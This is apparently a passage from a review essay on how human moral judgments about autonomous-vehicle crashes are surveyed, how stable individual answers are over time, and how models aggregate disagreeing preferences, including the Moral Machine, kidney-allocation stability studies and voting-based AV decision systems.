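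In everyday driving, an AV must distribute small risks among road users, for example when it chooses how much room to leave a cyclist while a lorry is coming the other way. Braking does not settle such choices. In *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, Krügel and Uhl (2024) asked a representative sample of Germans to choose an AV's manoeuvres in interactive drawings of these situations. Respondents considered more than the chance of a collision and were willing to accept some risk themselves to protect other road users. This suggests that the conflict between buyers and everyone else is less severe when buyers face a slightly higher risk rather than certain death. However, people may be less willing to accept that risk in their own cars than in a survey.

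### Judging ordinary driving

*Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) uses everyday traffic scenarios rather than fatal crashes. It applies the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, according to which people judge a situation by the character of the person acting, the act and its outcome. In one scenario, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school reaches a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor collision. These three differences give eight versions of the story.

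The team invited nearly 4,000 professional ethicists, of whom 796 took part. The researchers excluded incomplete surveys, nearly uniform answers and suspected bots, which left 457 people. Each rated two stories, one about the parent and one about a man taking a cat to the vet, on a scale from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10. About half read the stories, and the others watched them as computer-generated videos.

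| Comparison | Difference in average rating, text | Difference in average rating, video |
|---|---|---|
| Good driver minus bad driver | +1.06 | +3.72 |
| Rule obeyed minus rule broken | −1.37 | +1.66 |
| No collision minus collision | +1.97 | +0.13 |

The medium affected judgments far more here than in Sütfeld and colleagues' life-and-death choices. People who read the scenarios rated drivers who broke the rule more favourably than those who obeyed it, while people who watched them on video did the opposite. A collision lowered ratings by almost two points in text but made no significant difference on video. Obeying the rule had a clear effect in each format, but the two effects nearly cancelled out when averaged.

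Cecchini and colleagues suggest that readers may have imagined circumstances that excused the violation, or paid less attention to it than to the rest of the story. Their design can't test these explanations. Perhaps a threat to someone's life dominates people's judgment however they learn of it, while the medium affects which minor details they notice. If so, judgments in a dataset about ordinary driving would depend more on how researchers presented each case than judgments in a dataset about fatal crashes do.

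The ethicists who generally favoured virtue, rules or outcomes did not differ significantly in how much weight they gave to the matching part of the story. Cecchini and colleagues take this as a sign that AVs could follow shared ethical judgments. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 150 people, and the team's calculation of the smallest effect the study could detect did not cover these comparisons, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

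In a second study, the team recruited 206 students and kept 146, who each watched 15 videos in a room with a 360-degree screen. New scenarios included a driver having to make way for an ambulance on a mountain road. Across both studies, character had the strongest and most consistent effect, while rules and outcomes had less reliable effects.

This result is hard to apply to AVs, because the driver's character is the hardest part to transfer to a machine. The researchers argue that a driving style, such as how a car accelerates and brakes, can suggest good or bad character. But in the school story, the driver's character came from being a caring or abusive parent, not from driving style, so the result doesn't show that people would judge a smoothly braking car as they judge a caring parent. Rules and outcomes are easier to program, but their effects changed with the medium.

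### Could recorded driving replace surveys?

Recordings of real driving include what the drawings lack, such as uncertainty, time pressure, brakes and a driver whose own safety is at stake. Companies such as Tesla have enormous quantities of them. The recordings also show how people negotiate with one another, including how large a gap a driver leaves when merging and when a pedestrian trusts a car to stop. An AV that ignores these habits can be dangerous even if it follows every rule. Kallioinen and colleagues noted in 2019 that early prototypes had rear-end collisions partly because they braked when other drivers didn't expect it.

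Recordings reveal much less about what drivers value, because an action depends on beliefs as well as values. Suppose that moving over while passing a cyclist lowers the cyclist's risk of death by four in a billion and raises the driver's own by one in a billion. A driver who knows this and moves over must value the cyclist's life at least a quarter as much as their own. If the driver wrongly believes that the cyclist's risk falls by only one in a billion, moving over implies that they value the cyclist's life at least as much as their own. A recording doesn't show what the driver believed. A driver who stays close to the cyclist may be callous, may think it is safe or may not have seen the cyclist.

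Recordings also overrepresent the driver's side of the conflict, because they capture the steering and braking of someone inside the car. The studies of passengers and pedestrians show that being inside or outside the car can affect what people prefer. When a pedestrian jumps out of the way, the recording is evidence that they want to survive, but not of how much risk they think drivers may fairly impose on them.

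The bad habits in these recordings are also hard to filter out. According to figures cited by Kallioinen and colleagues, driver error or misconduct caused close to 90% of the more than 300,000 crashes with injuries in Germany in 2017. A company can leave out episodes that ended in a crash, but drivers who speed past a school usually don't crash. To exclude that kind of driving, the company needs people to make moral judgments about which of the remaining recordings show acceptable driving. Those judgments would cover situations that AVs encounter every day, but they would be of little help in deciding whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, because few drivers ever face that choice and a recording of one who did might show only a reflex.

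## Would the same person give the same answer again?

Test-retest consistency is how often the same person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. A respondent might decide on Monday that a car should hit a wall to save a cyclist, then decide the opposite about the same drawing on Thursday. A survey that ran only on Monday would record the first answer as the person's view and could not measure consistency.

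Awad and colleagues generated so many different scenarios for the Moral Machine that visitors almost never saw the same one twice. Even two scenarios about age differed in other ways. A visitor who spared a child in one and an elderly man in the other may have been inconsistent, or may have noticed that the second child was crossing against the light.

The averages stayed about the same when the team analysed only first sessions, but that doesn't show that individuals answer consistently. If every visitor answered at random, with an independent 74.5% chance of sparing the young each time, the average would hardly move, yet two answers from the same visitor would differ 38% of the time.

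### The same kidney patients, ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people the same moral questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each question, participants chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Each session had 60 questions, nearly all about new pairs of patients, but six pairs appeared in every session. In the second of the two studies, these six appeared twice per session, so participants who completed all ten sessions saw each pair 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the list of features to make the repeats harder to recognise.

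The second study described patients by the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, the hours they could work afterwards and their weight. Three of the repeated pairs had an obvious answer, and three were meant to divide people. The team recruited 30 people for the first study and 82 for the second through Prolific. They analysed those who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. They measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often.

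| Repeated pair (second study) | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Three easy pairs | 99.2% to 99.7% | 99.0% to 99.6% |
| Hard pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Hard pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Hard pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

On the hard pairs, people departed from their usual choice 12% to 14% of the time. Individuals gave their usual answer to a hard pair between 50% and 100% of the time, and only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on all six hard pairs. In the first study, only one pair really divided the participants, and they departed from their usual choice on it 10% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues summarise the rate across both studies as around 10–18%.

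These figures are higher than the rate at which two answers by the same person would match. Someone who flipped a coin 20 times would score 59% on average, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. A person who is 90% stable gives matching answers on two occasions only 82% of the time. The averages and standard deviations in the second study imply that two answers by the same person to a hard pair would match about 80% of the time. That is close to the top of the 73–81% range that Clayton and colleagues found when they repeated a political question moments later. The topics are too different for a proper comparison, but people may become inconsistent in less than two weeks.

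The team also fitted a separate model to each session and compared what the models predicted for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73.4%. The first figure is lower partly because each single-session model was trained on at most 60 answers, which made it noisier than the models used to compare different people, which were trained on up to 600. Boerstler and colleagues find the small difference between the two figures surprising, but the unequal training data makes it smaller. When the team simulated people who followed a fixed rule perfectly, models of separate sessions still agreed only 88.6% of the time. The fairer measure of inconsistency is therefore the nine-point gap between 79.6% and 88.6%, though this assumes that real people's rules are as easy to learn as the simulated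 one.

### Close calls and slow answers

People changed their answers most often when they seemed to find two patients almost equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature and added up the weights to give every patient a score. On the hard pairs, answers were less stable when the two scores were closer (rank correlation of 0.54 between score difference and stability). The number of features that differed mattered much less, since one easy pair differed in all five and was still 99% stable.

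Part of this link could be circular, because the repeated answers also helped to determine the weights. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, avoided this problem in a larger kidney study by estimating the weights only from pairs that did not repeat. But erratic answers make the estimated weights smaller, so an erratic person seems to find every choice difficult. Boerstler and colleagues had prevented this by rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size, a step that Keswani and colleagues don't mention. The two studies found the same link despite having different flaws, so it is probably real.

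The larger study asked participants to complete up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Its results come from the 404 people who completed at least three, out of the 1,227 who passed its attention checks. On average, they departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. People who return for a third session are probably more conscientious than those who drop out, so the whole group may have been less consistent than these 404.

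Rushed answers do not explain why people changed their choices. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, stability on all six repeated pairs was 93.1% when they counted every answer and 92.1% when they kept only answers that took at least nine seconds. On the hard pairs, answers that departed from a person's usual choice took a median of eight seconds, compared with six for answers that matched it. Discarding fast responses would therefore remove many of the more consistent answers. A close call could both slow people down and make them more likely to change their answer, so these times don't show that thinking longer makes people inconsistent.

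### Trolley problems a week apart

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, studied dilemmas closer to those about AVs. They presented 288 people, nearly all British, with six situations and asked in each whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not". About a week later, they judged the same six cases again, with the characters' names changed.

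About half of the ratings changed. Most of these changes were small, but an average of 14% of ratings crossed the midpoint of the scale, ranging from 8% for the most stable dilemma to 20% for the least stable. When people switched sides, they moved by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the scale. The switches were spread across many participants, with 54% switching on at least one dilemma and few on more than two.

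The average correlation between a dilemma's ratings in the two weeks was 0.66, where 1 would mean that participants kept their positions relative to one another. Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues (2017), in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, had also found 0.66 when 122 adults judged dilemmas in two sessions. The two numbers measure different things, though Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat the match as a replication. Helzer and colleagues averaged each person's five yes-or-no answers before correlating the sessions, which evens out some of the fluctuation in single answers. Their participants may well have been less consistent on any one dilemma than the matching figures suggest.

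Judgments about moral dilemmas don't seem to be unusually unstable for moral judgments. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020) found that they were about as stable as answers to two questionnaires on general moral attitudes.

### What carries over to vehicles

Boerstler and colleagues warn that other kinds of moral choice, including those about AVs, might give very different results. Their study's format is close to the Moral Machine's, because participants compare two descriptions with several features and decide who lives. The Moral Machine also resembles the trolley studies, because its car must stay on course or swerve. Both lines of research are therefore relevant, though neither measured answers about vehicles.

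It is safer to generalize the pattern than the percentages. People would probably give the same answer every time when choosing between five children and a cat, but sometimes change their answer when choosing between two adults who differ only in fitness. A study's overall rate of changed answers depends on how many close calls it includes, so no single rate applies to every study. Kallioinen and colleagues' cliff scenario would be a good place to look for inconsistency, because participants reported little confidence in their answers.

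The circumstances differ too. Kidney participants read a short list of facts and answered up to 600 questions, which gave them time to settle on a rule. Moral Machine visitors looked at drawings, typically for a session of 13 scenarios, and may have been playing for fun, so they would plausibly be less consistent. But most people have spent years in traffic and have never had to allocate a kidney, so they may have firmer views about cars.

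### A ceiling on prediction

Inconsistency limits how well any model can predict what a person will answer. Suppose someone faces the same scenario repeatedly and chooses outcome A with probability p, independently each time. Two answers match if both are A or both are B, so

match rate = p² + (1 − p)²

A model can do no better than to predict the answer that the person gives more often, which is right with probability max(p, 1 − p). If p is 0.9, the match rate is 0.81 + 0.01 = 82%, and no model can be right more than 90% of the time. Solving the equation for p turns an observed match rate m into a limit:

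highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2m − 1)) / 2

| Match rate | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 94.7% |
| 82% | 90% |
| 75% | 85.4% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% |

The ceiling on a model's accuracy is lower if some people waver more than others. Suppose 64% of people never change their answer and 36% flip a coin. Their answers match 0.64 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 82% of the time, as before. A model can predict the first group perfectly and the second only half the time, so its accuracy can't exceed 82%. A match rate of 82% therefore puts the ceiling between 82% and 90%.

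The calculation assumes that the two answers are independent. If people remember what they said and repeat it, the match rate will be too high and so will the apparent ceiling. The ceiling also applies only to predictions of individual answers. If 90% of the public will choose A, a model could predict that share almost perfectly without being able to predict which answers will be the exceptions.

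This kind of ceiling helps explain a result from Keswani and colleagues. They trained a small neural network on each participant's choices and tested it on choices it had not seen. They also split participants at the median on two measures: how often a person changed their answers, and how much the models of that person's separate sessions differed. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. A better network might not close this gap, because the unstable group's answers were harder to predict.

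### Noise and missing structure

A model may predict people's decisions poorly because people are unpredictable or because the model is too simple. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) looked for the second cause in the Moral Machine data. They trained several models on 80% of about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, then tested how often each model correctly predicted the rest.

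| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Every character counts equally | 57.1% |
| People count differently from animals | 63.0% |
| Each of the 20 characters has its own weight | 73.2% |
| The same, plus weights for swerving and for illegal crossing | 76.3% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

All of these models except the network add up fixed weights, like the scoring formula a vehicle might use. The network received the same information as the fourth model but could combine it in any way, so its 1.1-point lead came from patterns that fixed weights did not capture. It overtook the simpler models only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions.

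To see what the patterns were, Agrawal and colleagues grouped the decisions by scenario and looked for cases where the network predicted much better than the simple model. In one, a pregnant woman was crossing illegally in the car's path and a cat was crossing legally on the other side. Visitors saved the woman 77.9% of the time. The network predicted 79.7%, but the simple model predicted only 41.1%, because its fixed weights penalised illegal crossing and swerving. Visitors apparently cared much less about those things when the choice was between a person and an animal. The simple model also underestimated the effect of age. When the only difference was a man on one side and a boy on the other, visitors saved the man in 11.3% of cases, but the model predicted 41.7%.

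The researchers then added six terms to the simple model to mark the kind of choice a scenario presented, such as people against animals or young against old. Its accuracy rose to 77.1%, and it was still simple enough for a person to read. But the new terms correspond to the six types of scenario that the Moral Machine's designers built into the website, where one feature often stood out. Real streets seldom present such clear contrasts, so the terms are less useful for a vehicle, and some of the patterns found with the network may reflect how people respond to the website.

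The remaining 22.6% is harder to interpret because the network had no information about who was answering, so its errors combine individual inconsistency with disagreement between people. The network may also have missed some patterns, which makes 77.4% a lower bound on what a model could predict from the scenario alone. If each visitor chose the more popular outcome with a probability of 77.4% in every scenario, repeated answers would match only 65% of the time. If instead 77.4% of visitors always chose the popular outcome and the rest always chose the other, repeated answers would always match, and a model with enough information about each visitor could predict every answer. The network would score the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires asking the same people again.

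### Slip, change of mind or no settled view

In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, answers to the easy pairs departed from a person's usual choice at most 1% of the time. If people press the wrong button or confuse the two patients equally often on easy and hard pairs, such slips can explain only a small part of the 12–14% of answers that changed on hard pairs. A subtler mistake, such as overlooking one line of a description, could explain more of them, because it would reverse a close call without affecting an obvious one.

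The correction that Clayton and colleagues propose applies one error rate to every question in a survey. If most errors occur in close calls, the correction will exaggerate preferences in the clear cases, where people make hardly any.

People might instead have changed their minds for good. To test this, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third week and kept 241 in the analysis. If nobody's views changed and each answer was an independent draw from that person's fixed tendencies, someone who switched sides between the first two weeks would have a 50% chance of switching again in the third. With 14% of answers switching overall, the chance for everyone else would be about 8%, so the odds of switching in the third week would be 11 times as high for those who had already switched. If every change were lasting, an earlier switch should not raise the odds.

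The researchers found that it raised them by a factor of 4.9. This rules out most changes being permanent, but the exact share can't be worked out from this figure because the statistical model also adjusts for how changeable each person is. Participants' own reports support this conclusion. About 16% said they had changed their mind after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it, and they accounted for only about a fifth of the switches. That figure is rough because people are poor judges of why they changed their minds.

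Keswani and colleagues found signs of a more gradual change. Participants whose answers were already fairly stable came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and looked only at the most important line. For the least stable group, models trained on one session became significantly worse at predicting later ones in three of four tests. These participants' views may have shifted, or fatigue may have made their later answers more random. Training a model on the last session and testing it on the first would help separate these explanations, since a real shift in views should make prediction hard in both directions.

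The best explanation for most of the wavering is that people have no settled view on close calls. This fits the stable answers on easy pairs, the longer response times and the tendency to switch back. It also covers people who are indifferent between two patients and pick either one. Boerstler and colleagues point out that such a person may have a consistent strategy, even though the result matters to the patients.

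The right training method depends on why the answers changed. If the changes are mistakes, a developer should average the answers or use a training method that tolerates noisy labels. If the person really changed their mind, the later answers should count for more, because averaging would make someone who was firmly for a rule last year and is firmly against it now look neutral. If the person has no settled view, the training data should record a near tie, and the car's behavior has to be based on something other than that person's preference, such as traffic law.

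Deleting unstable answers discards useful data about how a person weighs age against obeying the law. Almost everyone would save five people rather than one, so researchers learn little about those weights from that answer. They learn more from close calls, which are also where people waver most.

### Testing the remedies

Asking a person the same question several times and taking the majority answer works well against occasional slips, but does little if the person is undecided. The table shows the chance that their majority answer matches the choice they would make more often in the long run.

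| Chance of the usual choice | One answer | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 75% | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 59% |

Repeating questions is still useful because it identifies people who are undecided. The main drawback is that participants drop out. Only 132 of Keswani and colleagues' 1,227 attentive participants completed all five sessions.

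A simpler method is to ask people to confirm each choice. In their second study, Boerstler and colleagues did this with a window that named the chosen patient and let participants go back. Participants went back in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated pair. Either they had made few mistakes that they could recognise, or they had learned to click through the window. The window still did not make their answers to hard pairs stable.

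Confidence ratings could identify undecided people within a single session, if the answers people feel unsure about are the ones they later change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong recommend collecting these ratings but did not do so. As a rough substitute, they looked at moral ratings that changed without touching or crossing the midpoint, and found that 45% became more extreme in the second week, which gives no sign that people had grown more confident. A direct test would be to ask people how confident they are the first time and check whether low confidence predicts a different answer the second time.

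The benefit of giving people time to reflect is equally unproven. Slower answers were no more stable in the kidney data, but participants chose their own pace, and we can't infer the effect of a week's reflection from a few extra seconds spent on a hard question. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong suggest giving participants arguments against their judgments between sessions. If a random half received them, researchers could see whether reflection makes later answers more stable or just leads people to switch sides.

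The easiest improvement to AV surveys would be to repeat one early scenario at the end of each session, with left and right reversed. This would have lengthened a Moral Machine session from 13 scenarios to 14 and produced about three million pairs of answers. Inviting a small share of visitors back a month later would show how many of the changes in their answers last.

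## When people disagree, what should the model learn?

Even if each person always answered the same question the same way, people would still disagree with one another. A vehicle can follow only one instruction in a given crash, so a developer who trains it on human judgments has to turn conflicting answers into a single target. Averaging the answers, the obvious method, can hide how divided people are and can even favor the option most of them reject.

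### Countries and individuals

The best-known evidence of disagreement is the Moral Machine's three clusters of countries. Before grouping the countries, Awad and colleagues rescaled the nine AMCEs so that they varied equally across countries. The preferences for young and high-status characters were both much weaker in the Eastern cluster and much stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a much weaker preference for humans over pets, and strong preferences for women and for fit people. Each cluster had about the same preference for people obeying the law, and about the same preference for pedestrians over passengers.

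The rescaling lets a preference that hardly varies between countries shape the clusters as much as one that varies a lot, so two countries can fall into different clusters without differing much on anything important. But the clusters also appeared among people who looked only at the pictures, so they are not an artefact of translation.

Most differences between countries are in the strength of a preference rather than its direction, and a difference in strength often has no effect on what a car should do. If 80% of one country and 60% of another would spare a child over an elderly man, a car that follows the majority spares the child in both. The majorities would choose differently only when two considerations conflict, such as when the choice is between one child and two elderly people. Even then they may agree. Awad and colleagues found that people in collectivistic cultures cared less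 than people in individualistic cultures about both saving the larger group and saving the young, so the balance between the two considerations could be much the same in both kinds of culture.

Demographic traits mattered even less than country. Gender and religiosity had the most notable effects, both small. Awad and colleagues conclude that individual variations are "theoretically important, but not essential information for policymakers". The evidence supports this for differences between demographic groups, but reveals little about differences between individuals.

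Suppose that 78% of women and 72% of men would always spare the young, and everyone else would always spare the elderly. Two women picked at random would disagree 34% of the time, two men 40%, and a woman and a man 38%. Gender explains about half a percent of the variation in answers, and the other 99.5% is disagreement among women and among men. The same pattern can appear across countries. With the 80% and 60% above, two people from different countries disagree 44% of the time, while two people from the second country disagree 48%.

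A policymaker who read only the group averages would think people mostly agree. To find out how much they disagree, researchers need to know what each person thinks, but the Moral Machine collected very little data from each person.

### A model for each voter

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, whom they call voters, to build a separate model of each person. Their system is meant for crashes in which every technical way of avoiding harm has failed and the law doesn't settle what to do.

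They describe each outcome by 22 features: whether the people are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many there are of each of the 20 characters. They add the total number of characters as a 23rd. Each voter has a weight for every feature, and the model gives the probability that the voter prefers outcome x to outcome z as

P(x over z) = Φ(β · (x − z))

Here β is the voter's list of weights, and β · (x − z) is the difference between the two outcomes' scores. The function Φ converts that difference into a probability, so a difference of 0 gives 50% and a difference of 1 gives 84%. The software fits the weights to the voter's recorded choices.

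An AV can't run 1.3 million models in the split second before a crash, so Noothigattu and colleagues average all the voters' weights in advance to make one summary model. They prove that, for any outcome, this model comes closest to the mean of the individual models' scores, by a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions.

In the last step, the system holds a vote, using as ballots the spread of possible rankings of the available outcomes that the summary model implies. Different voting rules often pick different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that with this kind of model, every common rule, from counting first places to awarding points for each position, accepts the outcome with the highest average score as a winner.

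The system averages the voters' weights, which is mathematically convenient but removes the disagreements between them. Its ballots come from many noisy copies of one average voter, so it doesn't hold a vote in the ordinary sense. In practice, the car computes one score for each outcome and picks the highest.

### What 13 answers can say about 22 weights

The voters gave 14 answers each on average, just over one session of 13. Suppose someone spares a boy and a doctor and lets an elderly man die. They may care about children, about doctors or about saving two people instead of one, and a single answer can't separate these reasons. More answers narrow the possibilities, but 13 comparisons can't determine 22 weights, because at least nine independent combinations of the weights have no effect on any of the comparisons. For example, if no pregnant woman appeared in the session, the answers don't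 constrain the weight on pregnant women. Even unlimited data couldn't isolate the weight on the total number of characters, because the total is the sum of the other 20 counts.

A second difficulty is that when the 13 scenarios differ enough from one another, some set of weights will reproduce any pattern of answers, even one produced by tossing a coin. Doubling those weights then improves the fit, because the model assigns a higher probability to the choices it already predicts correctly. The best-fitting weights are therefore infinitely large, so the estimates depend on when the software stops searching. The formula that Noothigattu and colleagues maximise contains nothing to prevent this.

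Bad models of individuals can still produce a good average. Different voters saw different scenarios, so the gaps in one person's data are not the gaps in another's, and errors that point in random directions cancel out across a million people. Noothigattu and colleagues rely on this argument, and their simulations give it some support. They measured how often each step of the system picked the same winner as a slower but more faithful calculation:

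| Step | Data | Setting | Same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning the weights | Simulated | 20 voters, 10 features, 30 comparisons each | 84.3% |
| Learning the weights | Simulated | 20 voters, 10 features, 100 comparisons each | 92.4% |
| Learning the weights | Simulated | 40 voters, 10 features, 30 comparisons each | 89.3% |
| Learning the weights | Simulated | 20 voters, 20 features, 30 comparisons each | 74.6% |
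| Averaging the models | Moral Machine | Two possible outcomes | 98.2% |
| Averaging the models | Moral Machine | Ten possible outcomes | 95.1% |

Each simulated crash in the table had five possible outcomes, so random guessing would have been right 20% of the time. Doubling the number of voters improved accuracy, which fits the claim that errors cancel out, but doubling the number of features reduced it. No simulation had both as many features as the Moral Machine and as few answers.

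The 98.2% figure is the one most likely to mislead, because it measures only how often the summary model agreed with a vote among the individual models it came from. This tests the averaging step. Noothigattu and colleagues say they could not test the learning step on the real data, because nobody knows which outcome the actual preferences of 1.3 million people would select. If the individual models are wrong about the voters' preferences, the summary model can match their vote 98.2% of the time and still be wrong about those preferences.

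The simulated voters' preferences were also unusually easy to combine, because their weights all came from a single bell curve around a common average, with no opposing camps or distinct minority. A test that mixed two groups with conflicting views would have shown more about how the system handles disagreement.

Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 answers may be too few and suggest two remedies. The first is to ask fewer people many more questions. In a project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that distributes donated food, many of the few dozen participants answered as many as 100 comparisons each, and models of them predicted their choices with about 90% accuracy. The second remedy is to let each person's model learn from everyone else's answers.

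### Borrowing from the group

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) takes the second approach. It replaces the 20 characters with 18 features such as "young", "female" and "doctor", so an answer about a girl also gives information about boys. It then assumes that each person's weights on these features come from a bell curve around the average of their group, such as a country. This hierarchical Bayesian model estimates the group's average and spread at the same time as each member's weights. It also learns which weights are correlated. If people who value infants tend to value pregnant women, an answer about one helps to estimate the weight on the other.

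The researchers tested the model on samples of 4 to 128 people, drawn from the first sessions of 10,000 randomly chosen visitors. They trained it on eight answers from each person and used it to predict the other five. They reported that it was more accurate than versions that gave everyone the same weights and than a version that learned each person's weights separately. That last version did not improve with larger samples because it did not use one person's answers to predict another's.

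The way the model borrows from the group is easiest to see with a single weight. Suppose a person's own answers point to a weight of y, with an error variance of s², and the group has an average of m and a variance of τ². The best estimate under the model is

estimate = (τ² × y + s² × m) / (τ² + s²)

When someone has given few answers, s² is large and the estimate stays close to the group's average. As they give more, s² shrinks and the estimate comes to depend mostly on their own answers.

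This works well for typical members of the group and badly for the rest. Imagine that 90% of a country has a weight of +1 on sparing the young and 10% has a weight of −2, which means that they would spare the elderly. The average is 0.7 and the variance 0.81. If each person gives only a few answers, with an error variance of 3, the two methods make these mistakes:

| | Own answers only | Borrowing from the group |
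|---|---|---|
| Majority members placed on the wrong side | 28% | 2% |
| Minority members placed on the wrong side | 12% | 63% |
| Share of people who seem to favour the elderly (true share 10%) | 34% | 5% |

Borrowing raises the share of people placed on the correct side from 73% to 92%, so it would score much better on a test of overall accuracy. But it also makes most of the minority appear to support the majority. Kim and colleagues report overall accuracy and don't examine how well the model predicts people with unusual views. They also treat each test sample as one group, so a minority has no average of its own to borrow from.

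Whether this harms the minority depends on how a system uses the weights. In the example, borrowing raises the minority's weights and lowers the majority's by amounts that cancel, so the average is still 0.7 and a system that averages weights is unaffected. A system that counts the people on each side would record half as many dissenters as there are. Using such a model to report how divided a country is would therefore understate the division.

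### When the average opposes the majority

Averages also mix up how many people hold a view with how strongly they act on it. Suppose that 40 people always spare the young, so that each has a personal effect of +1. Another 60 lean slightly towards the elderly, with an effect of −0.1 each. The average is

(40 × 1 + 60 × (−0.1)) / 100 = +0.34

Of these people, 60% spare the young in 45% of their choices, and the other 40% do so in all of theirs. Overall, 67% of choices favour the young, which correctly gives an AMCE of 0.34. It would be a mistake to read that share of choices as a share of people, because 60% of these people lean the other way.

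The same arithmetic limits how misleading an AMCE can be. Nobody's personal effect can exceed +1, so an AMCE of 0.34 requires at least 34% of people to lean that way. If the AMCE is below 0.5, a majority could still lean the other way. In the Moral Machine, the AMCE for saving more lives (0.51) is just high enough to rule out an opposing majority, while the one for age (0.49) is just too low. The AMCE for status is 0.35, so little more than a third of visitors could in principle have produced the whole effect.

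This extreme case is unlikely for age. Agrawal and colleagues found that visitors saved the boy in 88.7% of choices between a boy and a man that were otherwise identical. Even if everyone who favoured the boy saved him every time, and everyone else chose at random, at least 77% of visitors would have had to favour the boy. Scenarios that differ in only one respect are much better evidence of what the majority prefers than an average over all scenarios.

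The average can't be defended by saying that people who care more should count for more, because a personal effect of +1 means only that age always decides what someone chooses, not that they care deeply about it. The 60 people in the example might look first at how many people would die and who is crossing legally, and use age only to break ties. Their effect would be small because ties are rare in random scenarios. In a crash where nothing differs except age, all 60 would want to save the elderly person, and they would outvote the other 40.

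Noothigattu and colleagues make a related criticism of a kidney-allocation system that other researchers developed in parallel with theirs. They point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, this doesn't make the young patient's life nine times as valuable to society. Their own method also has this problem, since it adds up different people's weights as if they were on a common scale. Suppose 40 voters have a weight of +4 on some feature and 60 have a weight of −1.5. The average is +0.7, and the summary model predicts that 76% of choices will favour the feature. A vote among the individual models would put the figure at 44%. The 40 have more influence on the average because their answers are more predictable. People's answers can be predictable because they feel strongly, follow a simple rule, or answered so few questions that the software found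 a perfect fit.

Choices alone can't distinguish these reasons, though response times might help a little. In 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans, Kim and colleagues found that people decided faster when the model predicted their choice with more certainty. They suggest using speed to estimate how differently someone values two outcomes. That would measure the intensity of preferences within one person, but it wouldn't show that one person's strong preference matters more than another's, because some people are just quick.

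### What happens to minorities

Feffer and Heidari (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analyse how averaging weights affects a minority group. They consider a population of two groups, each of which agrees completely within itself. When the groups disagree, the smaller group's preference prevails less often than its share of the population would suggest, and the shortfall grows as the groups' views diverge.

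A simple case shows why. Draw each group's weights as an arrow on a page, with one axis for age and the other for obeying the law. The wider the angle between the two arrows, the more dilemmas the groups disagree about. If the minority is 30% of the population, the arrows are equally long and dilemmas of every kind are equally common, the average arrow gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they disagree about | Disputes the minority wins |
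|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 170° | 94% | 4% |

At 170°, the arrows point in almost opposite directions. The minority's weights cancel part of the majority's, but the result still points almost exactly where the majority wants, so the minority has the least influence when it disagrees most with the majority.

Averaging still gives the minority more influence than a majority vote on each dilemma, which would give a group of 30% none. Whether averaging is unfair to the minority depends on the standard used. Letting each group decide a share of cases proportional to its size is a natural standard for a long series of small decisions, such as how much room to leave cyclists. It is harder to defend for a single rule that nearly everyone considers essential, because giving a dissenting 5% its way in one crash out of 20 would outrage the other 95%.

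People could also answer strategically once they know that their answers will guide real cars. Feffer and Heidari find that the groups may then never settle on a stable set of answers, and that wherever a stable set (a pure-strategy equilibrium) exists, the majority wins every dispute. This is probably because the majority can respond to whatever the minority reports by exaggerating in the opposite direction, just enough to bring the average back to what it wants. The minority has too few people to do the same. The Moral Machine's visitors had little reason to answer strategically because they were playing a game, but people would have a reason if a government announced a survey to set the rules for AVs.

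A model that learns from the majority may also learn its prejudices, especially if people answer honestly. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) imagine a culture that assigns less value to members of an ethnic minority. A model that accurately summarised that culture's preferences would build the bias into the vehicles. The designers could leave ethnicity out of the scenarios, as the Moral Machine did, but Kim and colleagues argue that this is itself an ethical choice. The result then no longer describes the culture accurately, and nobody has justified the remaining preferences.

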